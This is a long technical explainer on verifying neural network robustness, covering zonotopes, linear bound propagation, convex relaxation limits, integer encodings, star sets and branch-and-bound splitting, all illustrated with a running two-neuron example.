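A transformer processes a list of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of tokens, converts each token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses them to average the information from the other tokens. In ordinary layers, the verifier multiplies uncertain neuron values by fixed weights, but in an attention layer it has to multiply two uncertain quantities, once to compute the scores and again to form the average. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives these products as an example of what makes transformers extremely difficult to verify.

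The product of two affine functions of β contains terms such as β₁², which a zonotope cannot represent. The verifier keeps the linear part and encloses the rest in an interval. If the network in the running example multiplied z₁ by z₂, the product would be (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂², which lies between −1 and 1. This product has no linear part, and the simplest bound multiplies the largest absolute values of the two factors, 2 and 2, to give [−4, 4]. Expanding the product first would cancel the mixed terms and recover [−1, 1], but with thousands of variables, expansion creates millions of terms for each score.

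Softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, adds an exponential and a division. The weight of score sᵢ is

1 / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ).

Writing softmax in terms of score differences lets shared variables cancel before the verifier approximates anything. Suppose two tokens both have score β₁. Both weights are ½ for every input, and a zonotope gives this exact result because the difference is zero. A box treats the scores as independent, so it allows weights from 0.12 to 0.88. When the differences vary with the input, the verifier encloses the exponentials, adds them up and then encloses the reciprocal of the sum, and each enclosure introduces error. The result may also contain weights that do not sum to 1, unless the verifier adds that constraint.

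In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) enclose softmax with polynomials instead of linear functions, which they believe is a first. They use a more general kind of zonotope that can represent products.

### Curved and disconnected sets

Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the shared variables. A point of such a set has the form

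c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · α₂^E₂ᵢ · …)Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼHⱼ,

where every α and β lies between −1 and 1, the exponents E are whole numbers, and the last sum is an ordinary zonotope that collects errors. The set can be curved and need not be convex. It represents x₁² − x₂² exactly, and more generally the image of a polynomial zonotope under a polynomial map is another polynomial zonotope. In practice the number of terms grows with every multiplication, so the verifier has to limit their degree and number, which brings an error back in.

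Even polynomial zonotopes cannot represent a sigmoid exactly. Xie and Alanwar prove this by noting that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can describe any polynomial zonotope, but not the graph of a sigmoid. A verifier therefore needs an approximating polynomial and a bound on its error over the whole interval. The usual choice is a Taylor polynomial, which is very accurate near the middle of the interval but can be very inaccurate towards the ends. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], Xie and Alanwar report that a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times wider than the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial, which spreads its accuracy over the interval, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

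The Taylor expansion of the ordinary sigmoid around 0 converges only within a distance of π, and raising the degree does not help beyond that. For a steeper sigmoid, the distance is proportionally shorter. Using Chebyshev polynomials, Xie and Alanwar certified a digit classifier against brightness and contrast changes for which interval arithmetic certified nothing. They also report that the method has no advantage in some cases, such as purely polynomial systems, where both versions give identical sets.

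Hybrid zonotopes represent the graph of ReLU exactly, including its corner. They add variables that can only be −1 or 1, along with linear equations that connect them to the continuous variables. Each unstable neuron gets one such variable, which selects its active or inactive side. In the running example, two of these variables select among the four quadrants and give the exact range [0, 2]. With k of them, the set can have up to 2ᵏ convex pieces. The notation stays compact, but finding bounds becomes a mixed-integer problem, which is where the exponential computation occurs.

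*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) limits the number of two-valued variables. It ranks the unstable neurons of all layers by the area of their triangles and relaxes some of them to stay within the limit. Treating more neurons exactly does not always improve the bound. In the running example, if only one of the two neurons is exact, the upper bound on y is still 3, because at (1, 1) the exact neuron contributes 2 and the triangle of the other allows 1.

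Zhang and Xu study a physical system that is controlled by one network and whose motion is modeled by another. The same sets can be used for such systems, with the states reachable after one time step becoming the input set for the next. CORA's developers give the example of a car that must keep a safe distance over some period. Errors accumulate over time steps as they do over layers, which is one reason why control researchers focus so much on curved sets.

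### Tools and network sizes

Three of the leading tools in VNN-COMP 2026 rely on these shapes. PyRAT, in third place, combines several kinds of zonotope and entered all the benchmarks. Its team says it can handle the new specifications in VNN-LIB 2.0 because it uses zonotopes that relate several inputs and networks. NNV, in fifth place, uses star sets, with a zonotope as a filter in one of its coarser passes. For networks too large for star sets, it offers a statistical method with only a probabilistic guarantee. CORA, in sixth place, propagates many zonotopes at once on a graphics processor.

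The ranking is weak evidence of which shape is best. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, and a tool gets no points for those it skips. CORA entered 19 of the 30, and nnenum, which finished eleventh, entered 12. The tools also differ in how they split problems and search for counterexamples. Vibecheck, the runner-up, combines zonotopes and star sets with linear bounds and an integer-programming solver. Its developers produced the code in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

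Transformers in the competition are still small. Its vision-transformer benchmark uses networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while the convolutional network VGG16 in another benchmark has 138 million. Research on language models has studied larger transformers but makes weaker claims. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* applies CORA's zonotopes to parts of models such as GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses a different technique on single attention heads of the same model.

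*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that the most likely next token of the full GPT-2 model, which has 12 transformer blocks and 50,257 possible next tokens, stays the same under small perturbations. The method encloses the network's derivatives in a zonotope and relies on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54 per cent of 50 samples at radius 0.002, but some certificates issued with that multiplier were false. A multiplier of 2 lowered the share to 40 per cent, and tests on 150 combinations of sample and radius found no false certificates. Those tests cannot show that the multiplier is always large enough, so the method has not been proved sound, and its verdicts are weaker than those of a zonotope propagated with proven error bounds.

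Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard programs for interval and linear bounds keep all their matrices on a single graphics processor. Their method spreads the matrices over several. It builds on the software behind α,β-CROWN, the winner of the competition. α,β-CROWN keeps an interval for each hidden neuron and works backwards from the output with linear bounds, rather than carrying a zonotope or star set forward.

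## Linear bounds, and the limits of relaxing one neuron at a time

Methods based on boxes, zonotopes and star sets work forward from the input. A verifier can also work backwards from the output. It writes the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer, replaces each neuron there with a linear function of the previous layer, and continues until only the input remains. This gives an upper and a lower bound on the output, both linear in the input and therefore easy to maximise or minimise over a ball.

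According to *GEAR* (2026), the verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly introduced this approach for ReLU networks, and the auto_LiRPA library later extended it to arbitrary computation graphs. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) reported in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that DeepPoly was more precise than earlier methods and still scaled to large networks. They also used it to prove for the first time that a network withstands image rotations that use linear interpolation to compute new pixel values.

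### From the output back to the input

For an unstable neuron whose input z lies in [l, u], the verifier uses two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with an adjustable slope α. A stable neuron needs no approximation, since its output is always z or always 0.

In the running example, the upper line is z/2 + 1 for both neurons. Substituting it for each ReLU gives y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, so y is at most 3. The star set gives the same bound, but here the verifier doesn't need to solve a linear program.

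The general procedure repeats this substitution. Let v be the quantity to bound, such as the score of another class minus the score of the predicted class, and suppose the verifier already knows that v ≤ Aₖaₖ + dₖ, where aₖ is the output of layer k, Aₖ is a row of coefficients and dₖ is a constant. It then takes two steps:

1. Replace each neuron's output by a line in its input. If the neuron's coefficient in Aₖ is positive, use the upper line. If it is negative, use the lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. This gives v ≤ A′ₖzₖ + d′ₖ.
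2. Substitute zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ. The new coefficients are Aₖ₋₁ = A′ₖWₖ, and the new constant is dₖ₋₁ = d′ₖ + A′ₖbₖ.

A lower bound on v works the same way with the two lines exchanged. At the input, the verifier has v ≤ A₀x + d₀, and over the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ this gives

v ≤ A₀x₀ + d₀ + ε‖A₀‖₁,

where ‖A₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The worst perturbation raises every coordinate with a positive coefficient by ε and lowers every coordinate with a negative one by ε. Other balls need the dual norm of the coefficients, which is their ℓ2 length for an ℓ2 ball and the largest absolute coefficient for an ℓ1 ball. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies such bounds to systems controlled by networks, describes ℓ∞ balls as the most common choice.

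In the running example, A₀ is (1, 0), whose dual norm is 1 in all three cases. The shape of the ball still affects the bound because it changes l and u. On the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, z₁ and z₂ lie between −√2 and √2, the upper bound becomes x₁ + √2, and y is at most 2.42. This proves class A at t = 2.5 on the disk, but not on the square.

Backward substitution avoids the main weakness of boxes. When two layers apply the example's matrix without activations, substitution turns the coefficients (1, 0) into (1, 1) and then (2, 0). This gives the exact bound of 2, while the box gives 4.

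The verifier needs l and u for every unstable neuron before it can draw the lines. It can get them by running the same procedure from each hidden neuron, once for the upper bound and once for the lower. If all layers have the same width, this takes about as many multiplications as one forward pass per neuron in the network. Using interval bounds for the hidden layers takes much less computation, but it makes [l, u] wider and the lines looser.

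### Choosing the lower slope

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound. For positive z, αz is at most z, and for negative z it is at most 0, so the line never rises above ReLU. The choice can still make a large difference to the result. If both neurons in the running example have slope α,

y ≥ αz₁ + αz₂ = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

Slope 1 gives a lower bound of −2, slope ½ gives −1, and slope 0 gives the exact minimum, 0. The zonotope also gives −1 because the lower edge of its parallelogram has slope ½.

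A natural rule is to choose the slope that minimises the area between the two lines, which is 1 if u is greater than −l and 0 if it is smaller. In the running example every slope leaves an area of 4, so the rule does not determine a slope, even though the lower bound on y depends entirely on it. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) makes the general point that the lines that fit each neuron best need not give the tightest bound on the output.

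α-CROWN therefore chooses the slopes by their effect on the final bound. It treats each slope as a variable, computes the derivative of the bound with respect to it, takes a small step in the direction that improves the bound, and keeps the slope between 0 and 1. Starting from α = 1 in the running example, the derivative of −2α is −2. A step size of 0.25 moves α to 0.5 and the bound to −1, and the next step reaches 0. Because every slope along the way is valid, the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best bound it has found. This is a useful contrast with DeepGO, where a poor estimate of the Lipschitz constant could make a "safe" verdict false. A poor slope only makes the bound looser.

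The same freedom exists for other activations, where one can pick a slope and then shift the line until it lies entirely below the function. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* does this for functions such as Mish, a smooth relative of ReLU. It first encloses the function between two piecewise linear curves.

Better slopes do not help with class A at t = 2.5, though. The proof needs an upper bound on y. Both ReLUs enter y with positive coefficients, so the verifier uses only their upper lines, which have no free slope, and the bound stays at 3.

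### Solving the relaxation exactly

Backward substitution uses one line per neuron. The triangle relaxation, which *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) credits to Ehlers (2017), keeps all the constraints at once, as a star set does. In the running example, where a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the two ReLUs, the linear program maximises a₁ + a₂ over the input square and the two triangles, and again gives 3. No solver can lower this value, because the triangles allow a₁ = a₂ = 1.5 at the input (1, 0).

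The two methods agree because adding up a linear program's constraints with non-negative weights proves an upper bound, and backward substitution is a quick way to choose those weights. For ReLU networks, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's answer if both methods use the same intervals for the hidden neurons. α-CROWN can do better than a linear program with fixed intervals because narrower intervals give smaller triangles, and the α,β-CROWN verifier, as Ladner and colleagues describe, optimises the bounds of the hidden layers together with the final one.

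For products, such as those in attention, using one plane at a time can give much looser bounds. The standard enclosure of a product of two bounded numbers, the McCormick envelope, has two upper planes and two lower ones. *GEAR* explains that a linear program keeps all four, while backward propagation uses one for each product, chosen by the sign of its coefficient. For z₁z₂ in the running example, the two upper planes are 4 + 4x₂ and 4 − 4x₂. Either one alone gives an upper bound of 8, which is worse than the bound from multiplying the intervals. Together they give an upper bound of 4, while the true maximum is 1.

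### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, researchers had proposed many verifiers built on linear relaxations, but it was unclear how much further these could improve. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) brought all the linear-programming verifiers they knew of into one framework, which relaxes each activation separately. They then solved the best relaxation in that framework exactly instead of approximating it. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years and covered several MNIST and CIFAR networks, some trained normally and some trained for robustness.

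Salman and colleagues measured the gap between the existing verifiers and PGD, an attack that follows the network's gradient. The true robustness lies somewhere in that gap. Solving the relaxed problem exactly did not narrow it significantly, and they concluded that methods that relax one neuron at a time probably face an inherent barrier.

It is a mathematical fact that no method in the framework can give a tighter bound than the exact solution of the relaxation, just as no choice of slopes brings the upper bound on y below 3 in the running example. Experiments on particular networks found that the remaining gap is large, but training can shrink it by producing networks with fewer unstable neurons. A weak attack could also account for part of the gap, but not in the running example, where the input (1, 0) reaches the true maximum of 2 and the whole difference comes from the relaxation.

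### Functions that a relaxation can bound exactly

The experiments left open whether one could design a network to suit its verifier. Even interval bounds are exact for some networks. If no weight is negative, for example, the lowest corner of the input box gives the lowest output and the highest corner gives the highest. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that every continuous function on a box can be approximated closely by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are nearly exact. But such networks can be enormous, and the proof gives no way to train them. Mirman, Baader and Vechev later proved that for any network that classifies just three points, interval analysis fails to prove some true specification about those points.

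Triangles are tighter than intervals, yet they fail on a very simple function, the larger of two numbers. Let p and q lie between 0 and 1, and write

max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q).

The input to the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, so its upper line is (p − q + 1)/2, and the upper bound on the maximum is (p + q + 1)/2. This bound reaches 1.5, although the maximum of p and q is never above 1. Writing the function as a different network doesn't always help. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that for some functions of several variables, no ReLU network that computes the function has exact bounds under a single-neuron relaxation.

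*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) studies relaxations that constrain several neurons together. Its negative results show that enclosing each layer in the smallest possible convex set still gives inexact bounds for some ReLU networks. The same is true of sets that span any fixed number of layers, and of networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

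For example, suppose a small network has an input x between −1 and 1, and its first layer computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). The rest of the network returns the smaller of a and b, computed as a − ReLU(a − b). The output is always 0, because a and b are never both positive. But the first layer can produce both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any convex set that contains its outputs also contains the midpoint (½, ½), where the later layers return ½. Adding linear constraints on that layer cannot remove this error, because the set they define is still convex.

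The paper does show that for every continuous piecewise linear function, some network computes the function and has exact bounds under a multi-neuron relaxation applied layer by layer. In the example above, a network with all weights equal to zero computes the same function and has exact bounds. For the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1, a simple network is enough, with a relaxation whose complexity does not grow with the number of inputs. These results only show that a suitable network exists, so they are of limited help in verifying a network that has already been built.

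### Constraining neurons together

In the running example, one joint constraint closes the gap. The output y is a convex function of the inputs, so on the square it lies below any linear function that matches it at all four corners. Its values there are 2 at both corners with x₁ = 1 and 0 at both corners with x₁ = −1, which x₁ + 1 matches. Therefore

a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

Adding the two separate upper lines gives the same expression with a constant of 2 instead of 1. The separate lines allow both neurons to exceed their true values at the same input, which the joint constraint rules out. At t = 2.5, the joint constraint proves class A on the whole square with a margin of at least 0.5.

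Such constraints are hard to find in a large network. A layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Each neuron in a group can be active or inactive, so a group of k has up to 2ᵏ cases to enclose. Practical methods select a small share of the groups and approximate their convex sets, which loses some of the precision.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also responds to the barrier. It still relaxes one neuron at a time, but treats the ReLU as a function of all the neuron's inputs rather than of their weighted sum alone. In the running example, this gives ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding them gives y ≤ 2, again the exact answer. The 2019 barrier therefore applies only to methods that relax each neuron as a function of a single number, not to every method that relaxes neurons separately. Huchette, Ma and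 colleagues report in the paper that their fast propagation method surpassed the best possible result within the barrier on networks from the ERAN collection. A full description of the relaxation can require exponentially many inequalities, so the verifier adds only those that the current solution violates. The method also describes the neuron's inputs by a box, which is exact for pixels but may not be for hidden neurons that depend on one another.

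### Cutting planes and their price

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that holds for the real network but excludes part of the relaxation. The joint constraint above is an example. Bound propagation can use it without solving a linear program, by adding the constraint's slack to the objective with a multiplier μ ≥ 0:

y ≤ a₁ + a₂ + μ(x₁ + 1 − a₁ − a₂).

The expression in brackets is never negative, so the inequality is valid for every such μ. For μ between 0 and 1, replacing the remaining a₁ and a₂ terms with their upper lines gives y ≤ 3 − μ. The bound falls from 3 at μ = 0 to 2 at μ = 1. A verifier can find good multipliers by gradient steps, as it does with slopes, and can again stop at any time. *GEAR* extends this idea from verification to general optimisation problems. It holds the relaxations almost entirely fixed and adjusts only the multipliers, so a step does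 not require a new propagation.

GCP-CROWN, a method in this family, gets its cuts from external mixed-integer optimisation programs. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that these programs scale too poorly for the cuts to help with large networks. Their method, BICCOS, derives cuts from cases the verifier has already proved during branch and bound. For instance, if the verifier proves that no counterexample has neuron 3 active and neuron 8 inactive, it can rule out that combination in the rest of the search.

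Linear constraints can also shrink the region itself, as in the zonotope's second pass, which proved class A at t = 2.5 without any joint constraint. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, add this to α,β-CROWN and also use the constraints to tighten the bounds of hidden neurons. With one constraint on a box, the tightest bound can be computed exactly and quickly. With several, the program handles them one after another, which is faster than solving them together but gives looser bounds. *Fit-LRP* (2026), which extends the approach to non-convex input regions, reports that clipping cut the number of subproblems by up to 96 per cent. That is the best case, and an average would better indicate what a user can expect.

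### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite programs relate all neurons to one another through their products. A ReLU with input z and output a satisfies a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. The relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and requires the matrix of these new variables to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products would be. The bounds are usually tighter, but the matrix for 1,000 neurons has about a million entries.

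*(DNN)²* (Rosen, 2026) describes a stronger version that also uses the fact that products of non-negative numbers are non-negative. Its bounds were consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite method and often matched the exact answer. To make the problem manageable, the method searches over a compressed form of the table. This search can stop below the relaxation's true maximum, which would not give a safe upper bound, so the method separately checks for a certificate proving that the result is optimal.

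Tighter relaxations do not always certify more inputs in practice. In an MNIST example in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026), a semidefinite verifier alone reached a certified accuracy of 22 per cent in 156 minutes. Running a linear-programming verifier first, and the semidefinite verifier only on the inputs left uncertified, raised certified accuracy to 36 per cent, out of a possible 48 per cent, and cut the time to 72 minutes. Maleki and Adibi explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge, so the gain is partly due to those failures.

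Verifiers that compute fast linear bounds and tighten them when necessary have done well in competitions. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that bound-propagation tools have won every recent VNN-COMP. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, optimises slopes on a graphics processor, adds cuts from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds remain too loose. For smaller networks, it passes its optimised intervals to an integer-programming solver.

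## Exact verification by case splitting, and what it costs

The linear bounds fail to prove class A at t = 2.5 because they allow each ReLU in the running example to return 1.5 at the input (1, 0), where it really returns 1. This error disappears once the verifier knows the sign of the neuron's input. If z is never negative, ReLU(z) is simply z, and if z is never positive, it is 0. An exact verifier therefore divides the inputs into cases according to these signs. For t = 2.5, three cases are enough:

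1. **z₁ is negative.** The first ReLU returns 0, so y = ReLU(z₂). Since z₂ is at most 2 on the square, so is y.
2. **z₁ and z₂ are both non-negative.** Then y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
3. **z₁ is non-negative and z₂ is negative.** Then y = z₁, which is at most 2.

Every input in the square belongs to one of these cases, so y never reaches 2.5 and the network assigns class A to the whole square. Three cases are enough because the sign of z₂ does not matter when z₁ is negative. Splitting on z₁ alone would not prove that y stays below 2.5, because the triangle for z₂ would keep the bound at 3.

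In general, choosing a sign for every unstable neuron makes the whole network affine on the inputs that produce those signs. The signs are linear conditions on the input, so a linear program can find the exact maximum of y for that case in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The difficulty is the number of cases, which can reach 2ᵏ for k unstable neurons.

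Many combinations never occur, especially when the network has few inputs. Each neuron in the first layer changes sign along a flat surface in the input space, and n such surfaces cut a d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons. For a layer of 50 neurons, the width of the ACAS Xu layers, this is 1,276 pieces with two inputs and about 2.4 million with five. With 50 inputs it is the full 2⁵⁰. Later layers cut the pieces further.

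### Why the general problem is NP-complete

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The hardest problems in the class are called NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them. Deciding whether a network has a counterexample in a given region is in NP, because a list of the signs of the ReLU neurons' inputs is a short proof. A linear program can quickly find the counterexample from the right list.

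Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the question is also NP-complete. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to find true or false values that satisfy every clause. The idea works with a single hidden layer. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and give the clause above the neuron

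ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).

With values of 0 and 1, this neuron returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network must also rule out values in between, so each variable gets the term

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere between them. Let the output y be 1 minus the sum of all these terms. Because no term is ever negative, y reaches 1 only if every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

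The variables range from 0 to 1, so the input region is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every variable is 0.5. At t = 1, the network assigns class A to that point, and the network is locally robust there exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, for networks with one hidden layer and very simple specifications.

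A counterexample is easier to check than a proof that none exists. It is short, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on it. The proof may have to list a huge number of cases, and nobody knows a way to make it short for every network.

Hardness in this worst-case sense implies that no complete verifier is fast on every network unless 3-SAT also has a fast algorithm. It does not imply that the networks people train are hard to verify, or even that every network built from a formula is. The VNN-COMP benchmark SAT ReLU, for example, contains 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded with the same number of neurons as above. According to Ladner and colleagues, four tools solved all 100 in 2026.

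Small networks can also be difficult to verify. In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, tools check whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, and the network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, but no other tool proved any of them safe.

The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to difficulty than the size of the network, but it depends on how the network is written. For any constant c,

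z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z).

Replacing an always-active neuron with the right-hand side doesn't change the function, but it adds two unstable neurons if z can lie on either side of c. The ReluSplitter benchmark uses this kind of rewriting to make old problems harder.

### Reluplex and the integer encoding

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues introduced with their proof, delays splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Each neuron has an input variable z and an output variable a, and at first the algorithm does not enforce a = ReLU(z).

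To find a counterexample at t = 2.5 in the running example, Reluplex needs a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2.5. Suppose it tries a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0.5. Setting a₁ = 2 requires z₁ = 2, which forces x₁ = x₂ = 1. But then z₂ is 0, so a₂ is wrong. Lowering x₂ to 0.5 raises z₂ to 0.5 and repairs a₂, but it also lowers z₁ to 1.5, so a₁ is wrong. Reluplex splits on a neuron's sign only if that neuron needs too many repairs.

When Katz and colleagues first ran the ACAS Xu problems with Reluplex, the times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. Some of the speedup comes from graphics processors, which Reluplex did not use.

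Reluplex's successor, Marabou, still has a simplex solver at its core but adds other methods. It placed third in the 2024 neural network verification competition (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, leave the case splitting to a general-purpose optimiser. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, they add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and require

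a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the second and fourth conditions force a = z. If δ = 0, the first and third force a = 0. The optimiser then maximises y over all the variables, and the result is exact.

These solvers usually start by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating δ from the last two conditions then gives a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle. The solver therefore starts with the same bound as the triangle relaxation, 3 in the running example, and improves it by fixing δ variables and adding cuts. This starting bound depends heavily on how tight l and u are. If the encoding used −100 and 100 instead of −2 and 2, it would still be correct, but the starting bound on y would be 101. This is why α,β-CROWN tightens the intervals before passing a small network to such a solver.

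### Exact star sets

Star sets can represent the cases directly. At an unstable neuron, the verifier splits the star set in two by adding the constraint z ≥ 0 to one copy and z ≤ 0 to the other. The neuron's value stays the same in the first copy and becomes 0 in the second. Both results are star sets, so the verifier can pass them to the next neuron. At the output, the union of all the pieces is the exact reachable set.

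Besides a verdict, this method can return every input that leads to an unsafe output. Each piece keeps its link to the inputs, so the verifier can add the unsafe condition and find all the inputs that meet it. In the running example at t = 1.5, three of the four pieces contain unsafe outputs. The inputs that lead to them form a trapezium and two triangles, which together cover 9/64 of the square. NNV offers this complete set of counterexamples as a feature.

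The pieces are independent, so several processors can work on them at once. But an exact computation that never discards a piece has to carry all of them to the output, including those that are obviously safe. Practical tools therefore combine exact splitting with over-approximation. According to Brix and colleagues' report, NeVer2 splits a star set only if its over-approximation intersects the unsafe region, and chooses the next neuron to split on by how early its layer comes or by the area of its relaxation.

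The success of this approach depends strongly on the network. In its 2026 results, nnenum, which uses star sets, solved 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems but only 22 of 180 in a benchmark of image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound applies the same economy to any method that can bound the output. It keeps a list of subproblems, starting with the whole region, and treats each one as follows:

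1. Compute an upper bound on y. If it is below t, the subproblem is safe, so discard it.
2. Otherwise, test one or more inputs. If one is a counterexample, stop and return "violated".
3. If none is, split the subproblem in two and add both parts to the list.

When the list is empty, the property holds. In the running example, the first bound is 3, so the verifier splits on z₁. The negative side has a bound of 2 and is finished. The other side still has a bound of 3, and splitting on z₂ lowers it to 2 in both parts. The whole proof needs five bounds.

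Which neuron is split affects how many subproblems follow. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes a rule called smart branching, which computes quick bounds for each possible split and picks the split with the tightest bounds. The computation needed for a proof is roughly the number of subproblems times the work of bounding each one. An integer-programming solver does a lot of work on each subproblem to keep their number small. Verifiers based on linear bounds accept many more subproblems, because a graphics processor can bound thousands of them together.

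#### Using the split in the bounds

Linear bounds computed over the whole input region do not use all the constraints that a split adds. In case 3, y = z₁ = x₁ + x₂. The smallest value of x₁ + x₂ over the whole square is −2, so the lower bound on y is −2, even though z₁ is never negative in this case.

β-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier. Because z₁ ≥ 0, subtracting βz₁ from z₁ can only lower it when β is positive or zero:

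y ≥ z₁ − βz₁ = (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂).

With β = 0 the bound over the square is −2, and with β = 1 it is 0, which is exact. The verifier adjusts the multipliers by gradient steps, as α-CROWN adjusts the slopes. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can account for the splits without solving a linear program for each subproblem.

#### Learning from finished cases

Cuts can prevent the verifier from proving similar cases again and again. GCP-CROWN can include cuts on the δ variables of the integer encoding in its linear bounds. When BICCOS uses a finished subproblem to rule out an active neuron 3 together with an inactive neuron 8, for example, the cut is

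δ₃ + (1 − δ₈) ≤ 1.

If the verifier reached the finished subproblem by splitting on exactly these two neurons, a cut like this excludes only a case that is already closed. BICCOS therefore tries to drop conditions that were unnecessary for the proof. Case 3 assumed that z₁ was non-negative and z₂ negative, but whenever z₂ is negative, y equals ReLU(z₁), which is at most 2 whatever the sign of z₁. The verifier can drop the condition on z₁ and conclude that every counterexample has z₂ ≥ 0. This shorter condition also applies in other parts of the search.

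NeuralSAT takes a related idea from programs that solve logical formulas. When it finds that no counterexample can have a particular combination of signs, it records a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the input region, usually by cutting a box in half along one coordinate. This narrows the intervals of many neurons at once, which shrinks their triangles and makes some neurons stable, although it doesn't fix any signs directly.

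In the running example, cutting the square at x₁ = 0 gives an upper bound of 1.33 on the left half and 2.67 on the right. Cutting the right half again at x₁ = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. All three boxes now have bounds below 2.5, which proves class A at t = 2.5. Cutting along x₂ first would be a poor choice because the bound would be 2.67 on both halves, so neither would be verified.

Three boxes work as well as three sign cases here only because t is well above the true maximum of 2. At t = 2.01, halving along x₁ takes eight cuts and nine boxes, and the number keeps growing as t approaches 2. The three sign cases prove class A for every t above 2. Neuron splitting also always terminates for ReLU networks, because the verifier eventually has no unstable neurons left to split.

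Input splitting works best with few inputs. Cutting every input once gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but about 10²³⁶ for a digit image with 784 pixels. For an image, splitting on neurons is usually more efficient, because a few neurons may account for most of the error while no single pixel does. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA splits both inputs and neurons at once.

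Another advantage of input splitting is that it applies to any activation function. A sigmoid is not linear on either side of zero, so fixing the sign of its input still leaves some error in a linear approximation. α,β-CROWN handles such functions with GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions.

#### Clipping the region

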